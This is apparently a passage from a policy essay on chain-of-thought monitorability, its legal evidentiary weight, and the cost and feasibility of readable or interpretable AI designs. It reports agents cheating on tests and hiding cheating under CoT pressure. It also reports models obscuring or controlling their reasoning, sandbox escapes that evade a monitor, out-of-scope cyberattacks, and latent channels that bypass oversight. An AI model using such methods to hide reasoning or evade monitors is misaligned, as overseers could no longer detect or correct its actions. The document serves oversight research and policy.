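The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 80 of those 100, a true positive rate of 0.80, and clears 855 of the 900 honest runs, a true negative rate of 0.95. Its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flagged runs by coin toss would score 0.25. One that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the runs but would score zero. Because the score doesn't depend on how often the agent cheats, researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. For hint experiments, researchers adjust the true positive rate because they know only the minimum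 number of answers that the hint caused.

Monitors given only a model's actions and final answers performed poorly or moderately. Those given only the CoT did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Longer CoTs were usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably oversee future systems from actions or short CoTs alone unless monitors improve greatly.

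The failures fit the argument from necessity fairly well. In one outcome test, the model lacked a tool or an image it needed, and the monitor had to notice if the model claimed to have finished anyway. Such false claims take no planning, and monitors missed some of them. In the other outcome tests, the apparent misses the team examined seemed to come from wrong labels. OpenAI also reports very low monitorability on a test of flattery, in which a model judged a personal dispute and tended to side with the user. Flattery, like a hint, can influence a model's judgment without the model reasoning about that influence.

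These results have limits. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the CoTs of other OpenAI models more easily than those of competitors. Some of the tasks were artificial, and a test measures only whether a monitor can detect the behaviour being tested. The paper's optimistic conclusions about medium and long CoTs were also based on models that Astra has since overtaken.

In an experiment resembling cross-examination, researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", while its original CoT was still in its context. The follow-up helped monitors, especially when the original CoT was short, but less so when they saw the model's reply without its new CoT. A lawyer questioning the archive's agent should therefore ask for its reasoning as well as its answers.

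### What the 2026 system cards found

Astra's system card used an updated version of this suite. Monitors given only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol for most CoT lengths, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. When OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length, the gap mostly closed for long ones but remained in the patient-opinion test and a test of destructive actions. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

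Differences in how models word their reasoning may be more troublesome for a court. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra more often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate, but a jury could easily read a CoT like Astra's and see nothing wrong.

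The card also reports abilities that could make a CoT less trustworthy in future:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its CoT (OpenAI, CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about how to write its CoT (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without a CoT (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

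The first two rows measure controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its CoT, such as to reason only in lower-case letters or without certain words. The older GPT-5.5 did this in 1.7% of CoTs in the same length range. In one example, the tester told Astra not to think about a trivia question while reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and then answered. This shows that a fluent CoT can have nothing to do with the answer, though it doesn't show that Astra misleads anyone without being told to. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to hide misconduct from monitors, but apparently not on tasks that it needed a CoT to complete.

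The last row bears directly on the argument from necessity. AISI rated competition problems by how long they take a person and found the solving time at which the model succeeds on half of them. Its figures in the card are lower than those in the Chinese news report but show a similar jump. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. If the jump is real, Astra can now do much of the reasoning that Sol had to write down without writing it down.

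OpenAI says that if monitorability declines as much again in later models, it would soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that confidence should fall now. For legal purposes this objection is right, because a court has to judge the CoT of the model that caused the harm, and the developer's own tests already show that Astra's CoTs reveal less than Sol's.

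Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, according to Davies and Bearman. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its CoT slightly better than an earlier preview version when testers used the most effective prompt. Anthropic's audits also keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models have been improving on that measure. A model's reasoning can therefore become more faithful even as the model gets better at controlling it.

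Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", but also described its CoT as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. It found that Argon controls its CoT no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length. This offers limited reassurance, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this measure than any current model, as Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google also describes a small experimental run, not part of any product, in which training put pressure on the CoT and the share of cheating the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

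All three developers therefore report some difficulty, but nobody can tell from their reports whose model is easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman found that the companies use different tasks, definitions and monitors. A regulator setting a minimum score would first have to choose a common test.

### How much weight could a court give a CoT?

A chain of thought can be strong supporting evidence that an agent knew or planned something. It is much weaker evidence of innocence, and even weaker evidence of which of several factors decided a judgment.

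A court could probably admit a model's chain of thought (CoT) as evidence. US hearsay rules cover statements by people, and courts have generally not applied them to output a machine generates by itself. If an expert interprets the CoT, the judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable and may consider its known error rate. In 2025 the committee that drafts US federal court rules proposed a similar check for some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. An error rate measured on Sol would be a poor guide to Astra's, so the expert would need tests of the model involved, preferably on tasks like the one that went wrong.

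An incriminating CoT deserves more weight than an innocent-looking one. Of the 100 archives, 60 are cases of misuse and 40 are honest mistakes. Suppose, as in the worked example above, that a careful reader finds an incriminating sentence in 80% of the misuse cases and wrongly sees one in 5% of the honest cases. The reader then flags 48 cases of misuse and 2 honest mistakes, so 96% of the flags are right. Of the 50 cases with no flag, 12, or 24%, are still misuse.

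Now suppose a newer model writes less, and the reader finds the sentence in only 40% of misuse cases. The reader flags 24 cases of misuse and 2 honest mistakes, so a flag is still right 92% of the time. But 36 of the 74 unflagged cases are also misuse. The odds of misuse are now almost even when the CoT looks innocent, so such a CoT is too weak as evidence to clear a developer that must disprove a presumption of malfunction.

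The developer would benefit from that decline under ordinary rules. If archives won only the flagged cases, the developer would pay $100 million with the more informative CoTs, $52 million with the less informative ones, and $50 million with an unreadable agent. A penalty that applied only when a model wrote no CoT would miss most of this problem, because a developer can save nearly as much with a vague CoT.

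The court would also need the original text. Some companies give customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks by Astra. Even a complete set of summaries could leave out the sentence about the password.

A CoT is better evidence of what an agent considered than of why it acted. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises, in which it sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task. AISI examined a group of runs that were especially likely to lead to this, and in every one Astra had considered the scope in its CoT. That is good evidence that the agent was aware of the limit, and the archive would want similar evidence to prove that its agent knew the page was for staff. But Astra also frequently considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and AISI could not yet tell how much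 this affected its behavior. The developer of an agent that did real damage could point to similar sentences and argue that the agent believed nobody would be hurt.

An expert can learn more about why an agent acted as it did by running it again under different conditions. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The archive's expert could rerun the agent with a clear notice on the maintenance page that it was for staff only. If the agent used the password just as often, the developer would find it hard to argue that the agent had misread the page, however innocent its CoT looked.

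## What does readable reasoning cost in capability and money?

A CoT monitor can use only what a model writes, and developers have commercial reasons to want models to write less. Text takes time and money to generate, and it carries less information than the long lists of numbers a model computes with. A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable pays to generate the text and gives up any gains from letting the model reason in those numbers instead. Estimates of this monitorability tax range from almost nothing to a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

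### Why text is a bottleneck

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, picks each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, so a token can carry at most log₂(129,000), or about 17 bits, of information. The model computes that choice from an internal state of 7,168 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 115,000 bits, more than 6,000 times as much. Most tokens carry far less than 17 bits. A choice among four equally likely words conveys 2 bits, and a word the model was certain to write conveys none.

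That ratio exaggerates the loss, because many of the numbers in the state are redundant. Later tokens can also use the internal states behind earlier ones through attention, the transformer's mechanism for drawing information from previous text. But in a 60-layer model, later tokens have only ten layers left in which to use a conclusion reached at layer 50, unless the model writes it down.

Writing also makes the model commit to one option. Suppose the coding agent's internal state gives a 40% chance that the refund bug is in the billing module, 35% for the tax module and 25% for the currency module. If it writes "I'll start with billing", the text leaves out the odds for the other two. It could write them all down, but every extra word takes another pass through all the model's layers.

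### Reasoning without words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without putting the steps into words. After each run, the model's final internal state is fed back in as the next input without being turned into a token. The model repeats this several times before it writes an answer.

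Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with latent ones, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. On grade-school maths problems, the model scored 42.9% with written reasoning and 34.1% with latent reasoning, but latent reasoning used only about 8 steps and tokens, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On a logic task that required searching through a network of relationships, latent reasoning scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. The researchers found signs that the latent state could represent several branches of the search at once.

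Coconut still needed written reasoning to learn from. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by training on easy problems first and gradually making them harder. Its model learned useful latent steps from the answers alone, and matched or beat earlier methods that also needed the intermediate steps. The tasks were small: adding long numbers, checking whether two points in a network are connected, and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. This direction is discouraging for oversight because latent steps learned only from answers don't start from human sentences. With a model trained like Coconut, someone might at least hope to translate the latent states back into the sentences it started from.

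A model with recurrent depth still writes out tokens but does more computation to produce each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes such a model with 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Two layers take in the text, four layers run in a loop, and two more choose the next token. With 32 loops, the computation behind each token is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers deep. Extra loops helped most on harder tasks such as maths. The model kept improving with more computation, up to about the amount used by an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

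Looping saves less money than a comparison of parameter counts suggests. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. But each looped model runs through its layers four times, so the larger one does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. The saving is mainly in memory, which helps a company that has to fit a model onto expensive chips, but the cost of an answer falls by far less than a factor of four.

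Designs that carry an internal state from one token to the next are a bigger problem for monitoring than designs that only repeat their layers before producing each token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer with 40 layers has an opaque serial depth of roughly 40 layers. If the model runs through its layers four times per token, the depth is 160, and it still has to write out intermediate steps on a long enough problem. If the state passes from token to token through all the layers, the depth is 40,000 and grows with every token.

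*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design of this last kind. The model carries its state through the user's prompt as well as its answer, so a model with 40 recurrent layers reading a 100,000-token file would do 4 million layers of sequential computation before writing its first word. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

Such designs also have drawbacks, which a fair estimate of the tax should subtract. An ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens of a known text at once, which is a large part of why companies can afford to train it on so much text. A model that passes its state along has to do at least part of its computation in order. Reinforcement learning also gets harder. In Zhang's design, the developer has to rebuild the state from the beginning of the prompt whenever training changes the model's parameters.

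The commercial evidence that loops improve capability is suggestive but confounded. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalisation, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an independent index of coding tasks, Astra was among the best models but not far ahead. *The Information* reported that OpenAI used loops in Astra. If so, they may have contributed to the jump, but better data, a larger model or more reinforcement learning may have too, and outsiders cannot separate these effects.

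### What legibility has cost in experiments

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the largest measured loss of capability. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were right. They then trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it in the first for correct solutions that the small model accepted and in the second for wrong solutions that the small model accepted. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and the solutions the larger model wrote in the first role became easier for people to check.

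Training for checkable solutions raised the larger model's accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. For example, if training for correctness alone took a model from 60% to 80%, training for checkable solutions would take it to about 70%. But after the model was trained for correctness alone, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions.

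DeepSeek gave up much less performance to make its reasoning readable. It trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, almost entirely through reinforcement learning, and the model's CoTs mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the CoT that belonged to the target language. This reduced performance slightly. In a test on a smaller model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little.

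These results differ partly because the two teams trained for different things. Kirchner and colleagues trained for solutions that a weaker judge could verify even when someone was trying to deceive it. DeepSeek's reward only encouraged the model to stick to one language, and a model can earn it with fluent sentences that leave out its real reason for an action. A regulator therefore can't infer from R1 that monitorability, like legibility, would reduce capability very little. The halved gain in the 2024 experiment doesn't show that monitorability would reduce capability a lot either, because that experiment concerned solutions written for a reader, not a model's private reasoning.

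In December 2025, OpenAI came closer to measuring the trade-off between monitorability, capability and computation. Its researchers trained a family of models using amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They gave each model the same further training on maths, science and coding, ran it at many levels of reasoning effort, and compared monitorability between models with similar capability. A small model thinking for longer could usually match a large model thinking briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it used more computation per answer and was sometimes slightly less capable.

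In an invented example, a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens to reach an answer, and a model with 100 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens to reach the same one. An ordinary model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the large model does about 800 trillion operations and the small one about 1,600 trillion. The small model's answer therefore costs twice as much. If the large model's answer costs 1 cent, switching to the small model adds about $180 million a year at 50 million answers a day. Users would also wait more than two and a half times as long for each answer, even if the small model wrote three times as fast. OpenAI did not count this delay.

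The experiment trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was a clear outlier, so the exact shape of the trade-off is unreliable. Substituting a smaller model works only where a company would otherwise run a large model at low effort. When a customer wants the best model at full effort, no smaller model can match it, and the tax becomes a loss of capability that more spending can't recover.

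Another form of the tax is training that a developer decides not to do. A company whose monitor catches an agent planning to cheat could penalise such plans during training. In experiments at OpenAI, a little of this training made agents both more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to keep cheating without revealing their intent in the CoT. A cautious developer therefore doesn't apply these penalties and gives up the early gains.

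However, readable reasoning makes monitoring cheaper. OpenAI found that a monitor's performance improved faster with additional computation when it could see the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. A company can also save money by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

The developer of an unreadable model would have to rely on monitoring without the CoT, so how well that works matters here too. The AI Security Institute asked models to break out of a sandbox, a simulated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with below 15% for models tested earlier. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try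 in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. The institute did not test the same monitor with access to the CoT, so we don't know how many escapes reading it would have stopped.

### The tenfold guess

None of these experiments compares a readable frontier model with the best latent model that the same money could build. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 policy paper, reports a survey in which people who work on technical AI safety guessed how much more efficient neuralese would be at the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The median respondent's central guess was a tenfold gain.

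If that were right, a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable might have to spend $10 billion to match what a rival could do for $1 billion. One of the paper's co-authors suggested that latent reasoning would probably win out even if the gain were only about threefold.

This is weak evidence. The sample was informal and the answers varied widely. The respondents worked on safety, so many of them may never have trained a large model with a new architecture, and they were forecasting the performance of systems that don't exist yet, at an unknown future date. Published experiments don't support a figure near ten. Coconut used a third as many steps on maths but got fewer answers right, and looped models mostly save memory. But a company with a tenfold advantage would have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

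The uncertainty is probably more useful to lawmakers than the median. A rule that works if the tax is 10% could fail if it is 900%, and a legislature would have to write the rule before knowing how large the tax is. The guess also covers only the tax from refusing one kind of architecture. More recent research suggests that readable reasoning is getting harder to keep even without a change in architecture.

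### Where monitorability is lost in training

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues examined how each stage of building a model affects two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. A model with high no-CoT capability could do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, and one with high CoT controllability could shape the reasoning it did write. Neither score shows that a model would do so, and OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect.

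During pretraining, the main driver is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, find the geometric mean, and invert it:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and companies have spent most of a decade reducing it.

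Models with lower perplexity tend to have higher no-CoT capability, plausibly because people rarely show their working. To predict the last number in "17 boxes at £23 each, for a total of £391", a model has to do the multiplication inside its layers, because the text leaves out the intermediate steps. Much human writing states conclusions this way, so the better a model predicts it, the more inferences it must be able to make without writing them out.

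draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together further evidence and finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after pretraining and its later no-CoT capability. A correlation across models can't isolate the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. The post asks all frontier companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. That would cost them little and would help outsiders predict how much the next model could do without writing.

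Some architectural changes also raise no-CoT capability. Loops are an obvious candidate because they deepen the computation behind each token. The effects of looping and low perplexity can add up, so a model with both could leave more of its reasoning unwritten than a model with only one.

Reinforcement learning has a less consistent record. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested the controllability of 13 reasoning models, and none followed the instructions in more than 15.4% of CoTs. Models often wrote in their CoT that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The controllability of OLMo-3, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. Yet the November study concluded that reinforcement learning can raise controllability.

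Both findings may be right. Reinforcement learning on maths alone rewards any working that leads to the answer, so it does nothing to maintain a model's habit of following instructions about style. Training on a wide mix of tasks, many of which reward following instructions carefully, could strengthen that habit and carry it over into the CoT. This is a guess, but it would fit Astra's much higher controllability than Sol's.

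In the December 2025 research, OpenAI measured monitorability directly during two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little, which seems to conflict with other results. Direct measurement is better than either proxy, but this result covers only two runs on older models. The company warned that larger runs might behave differently, and that length limits could teach a model to reason less in writing. Developers have good reason to impose such limits because they pay for every token.

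Finally, the November study found that training on model-generated data can also raise controllability. Companies now train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, including CoTs. If those CoTs followed a developer's instructions about style or content, the new model may be better at following such instructions in its own reasoning.

The AI Security Institute found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to, according to 凤凰网. But the models struggle to keep this up through tens of thousands of words. Longer reasoning also reduced this ability in OpenAI's earlier tests. This is another point in favour of a smaller model that thinks for longer, because its reasoning is harder for the model to control as well as easier for people to read.

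Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. OpenAI published this conclusion even though it relies heavily on such monitoring. According to Taylor and colleagues, the AI Security Institute had warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened.

### Why banning one architecture would not be enough

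Some researchers favour a ban on recurrent architectures, which carry their state from token to token and so remove any need to write out reasoning, however long the problem is. A regulator could also check for recurrence more easily than it could judge the quality of a chain of thought. If lawmakers could have only one rule about architecture, this ban would be a reasonable choice.

But a ban would not restrict ordinary progress, which can also make reasoning less readable. Suppose a task takes ten inferences, each depending on the one before. A model that can make four of them in a single run has to write down at least two intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Its successor has the same kind of architecture, with more layers and lower perplexity, and makes all ten inferences in one run. It writes only the answer, so the monitor has no intermediate results to read even though the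 developer has fully complied with the ban.

The distinction between looped and ordinary models is also less clear than it sounds. A stack of 60 layers that runs twice for each token has the same depth as an ordinary stack of 120. If the law banned only looping, a developer could build the 120-layer stack, which needs more memory but is about as opaque. A limit on opaque serial depth would apply equally to both, but it wouldn't account for whatever a model gains from using the same depth better.

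A regulator could instead try to limit how low a model's perplexity may go. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and use it in shared safety standards. He also publishes some of OpenAI's figures, even though they reveal the company's progress to competitors. His argument is about pacing AI development in general, but if lower perplexity increases no-CoT capability, this limit would also slow the loss of monitorability.

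Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much such a limit would slow capability gains. It measures the capability of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, by their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained 10 points in a year, a developer that could not lower its models' perplexity would still gain about 5. The remaining gains come from later training and longer reasoning.

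Giving up half of its progress each year would be an enormous burden for a developer, far larger than the slight loss that DeepSeek accepted, though the burden would be smaller if every competitor faced the same limit. Ivanov is unsure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into later training. That shift would partly help monitoring, because models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor. It would also mean more reinforcement learning, which could affect controllability.

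A ban on loops and a limit on perplexity would therefore cover different routes to silent reasoning. If a temporary rule of either kind held companies back for two years and then collapsed, they could apply two years' worth of additional computing power to the newly permitted designs at once, and capability might jump just as readable reasoning disappeared.

The tax might also fall. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage at the end of training that rewards a model for writing CoTs that are informative about its own output. Informativeness is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if reading the CoT raises the probability a reader gives to the coding agent's edit to the test file from 1/8 to 1/2, the CoT has supplied 2 bits. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets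 no practice at fooling one.

The extra training improved monitorability in all three models whose CoTs the researchers had deliberately made worse, for example by compressing them or by training the model against a monitor. In models with undamaged CoTs, it made unsafe responses easier for a monitor to predict. A developer could in principle add this stage to a model it had already built, which would be far cheaper than giving up an architecture. The weakness of this approach is that a CoT can make an action predictable without explaining it. A monitor that reads "I will now change the expected value in the test" knows what the agent is about to do, but not whether the agent believes the test is wrong.

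## Could developers comply with modular or interpretable designs?

A developer could comply with a rule against opacity by keeping a CoT readable, dividing its system into modules that exchange readable messages, building models whose parts people can inspect, or keeping an ordinary model and studying its internal states after training. These options differ widely in how ready they are to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates ways of governing AI as currently deployable, near-term (two to three years away), in need of research (five to ten years) or speculative, and the same scale is a useful rough guide to designs.

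### Splitting a system into modules

Suppose the surveying firm's agent had consisted of three models: a reader that visits web pages and reports what it finds, a planner that decides what to do, and an operator that carries out the planner's instructions. The reader writes, "A maintenance page gives a password and steps for lifting the download limit." The planner then writes to the operator, "Log in with the password and install the firmware." A simple program between the planner and the operator could hold any message that mentions a password until a person approves it, which could have saved the archive's server.

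The messages would also help a court, because they limit what each module could have known. As *KVMARK* (2026) explains, a model that receives text processes the words from scratch and gets none of the sender's internal states. If the reader's messages didn't mention that the page was for technicians, the planner couldn't have learned it from the page. A CoT doesn't provide this assurance, since a model can use information without writing it down. This kind of record may also suit existing law better than a CoT. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for multi-step agents will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a CoT.

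But the messages don't show why the planner sent its instruction, because the computation between the sentence it received and the one it wrote happened inside its layers. A developer could meet a rule that only required modularity by surrounding one enormous planner with a few trivial helpers. To prevent that, a regulator would have to limit how much reasoning each module can do without writing it out, using metrics such as opaque serial depth and no-CoT capability. Like a CoT, the messages may also drift from plain English if training rewards only the final result.

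*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how teams of AI agents perform without readable messages between them. Copies of one model acted as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In the text version, each wrote out its work for the next, while in the latent version the first three wrote nothing. Instead, each reasoned in latent states for up to 80 steps, much as Coconut does, then passed on its key-value cache, the stored numbers that attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. Across nine benchmarks and models of up to 14 billion parameters, the latent teams used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than the text teams, ran about four times as fast and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

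The gain in accuracy was not universal. On an easy science test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the readable text team scored 99.1%, slightly above the latent team's 98.8%, but used more than four times as many tokens (2,085 versus 490). A single copy scored 95.6% with 656 tokens.

Switching to latent messages is hard to regulate because it needs no retraining. The same models could exchange sentences during an assessment and caches the next day, so approving the architecture before release wouldn't guarantee that they keep communicating in text. Of the twenty governance mechanisms that Ansari rated, fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but this assumes that the company cooperates. Switching also makes the system much more opaque. If each model has 40 layers, three agents that take 80 latent steps each do roughly 9,600 layers of sequential computation before the fourth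 writes any text. When all the agents write text, the longest unreadable run is about 40 layers.

Models don't have to be identical to exchange caches. In *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), a 13-megabyte adapter translates one model's cache for another, and the exchange is 8.5 times faster than text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) counts 18 main methods of latent communication. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that breaks if someone tampers with a cache on its way between agents. A court could use the watermark to confirm that a message was authentic, but not to learn what it meant.

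Developers can deploy text hand-overs now, since most multi-agent systems already use them. A rule requiring them before risky actions, such as logging in with a password, would mostly preserve existing practice.

### Rules short enough to read

Some components need no separate explanation because a person can read them in full. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model. One of her examples was COMPAS, proprietary software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, but a few rules about age, sex and previous offences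 predicted rearrest about as accurately.

Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her evidence is strongest for data that is already a table of meaningful facts, such as a criminal record or a credit file, and much weaker for raw text, where nobody can list the useful features in advance. For example, no one has written a readable set of rules that can find a rounding bug spread over four modules of payments software. Requiring an interpretable design may therefore sacrifice almost no accuracy in credit scoring but an enormous amount in a coding agent.

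She also suggested two laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The milder law seems well suited to companies that sell a general language model for a narrow job, because it would show buyers whether the black box is more accurate than an interpretable model.

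A short readable component can also be part of a larger opaque system. Lenders could already use a language model to read a loan file and fill in a form with the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, then use a scorecard to make the decision. The applicant could check the facts and follow the arithmetic. This protection disappears if the form includes a box for "overall reliability, out of 10", because the language model effectively makes the decision when it fills in that box.

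### Routing a language model through concepts

A concept bottleneck applies the same idea inside a neural network. The network must first score its input on concepts named by people, then use only those scores to reach an answer. A network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might have to score bone spurs and the width of the joint. A doctor could then correct a wrong score and see how the grade changes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that standard bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they may discard useful information that none of the chosen concepts captures.

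The company Guide Labs has built a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, around a looser version of this design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to use them. Just before Steerling chooses a token, it combines the named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones that it learned for itself, and a remainder. The score of each candidate token is an exact sum:

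Score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For the token "install", named concepts such as "system administration" and "software updates" might add 3.8 points, unnamed concepts 1.0 and the remainder 0.6. Concepts would then account for 4.8 of the 5.4 points, or 89%, but named concepts alone would account for only 70%. Steerling's figure of about 88% (before its final stage of training) counts both kinds, so the share from named concepts could be lower.

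The list of concepts would give a court incomplete evidence. A high score for "system administration" doesn't show whether an agent thought it had permission. Madsen and colleagues also warn of concept leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. A rejected job applicant could then see an innocent-looking list even though the model had used her sex. The concept scores still come from the layers of an opaque transformer, and the team does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

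Guide Labs trained models with and without concepts, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. Using concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. But when the team tried removing the remainder, so that concepts would account for everything, the model lost so much capability that they put it back in. The trade-off that Rudin disputed seems to return when an overseer insists on a complete account.

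Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which probably explains part of the gap. After being trained to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on another set of tests, compared with 55.4% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/130 of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. For a frontier developer, this design falls between feasible in the near term and dependent on further research.

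### Tracing circuits in sparse models

A more ambitious approach makes the individual connections readable. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others, so a single calculation is spread over much of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most connection weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then deleted the parts of the model that weren't necessary. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

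A circuit with nine connections determines whether the model closes a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong bracket, and it did. Being able to predict a failure from the mechanism alone shows a much stronger kind of understanding than a readable CoT provides.

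Sparse models are prohibitively expensive because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues also needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand, even though their models were small. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

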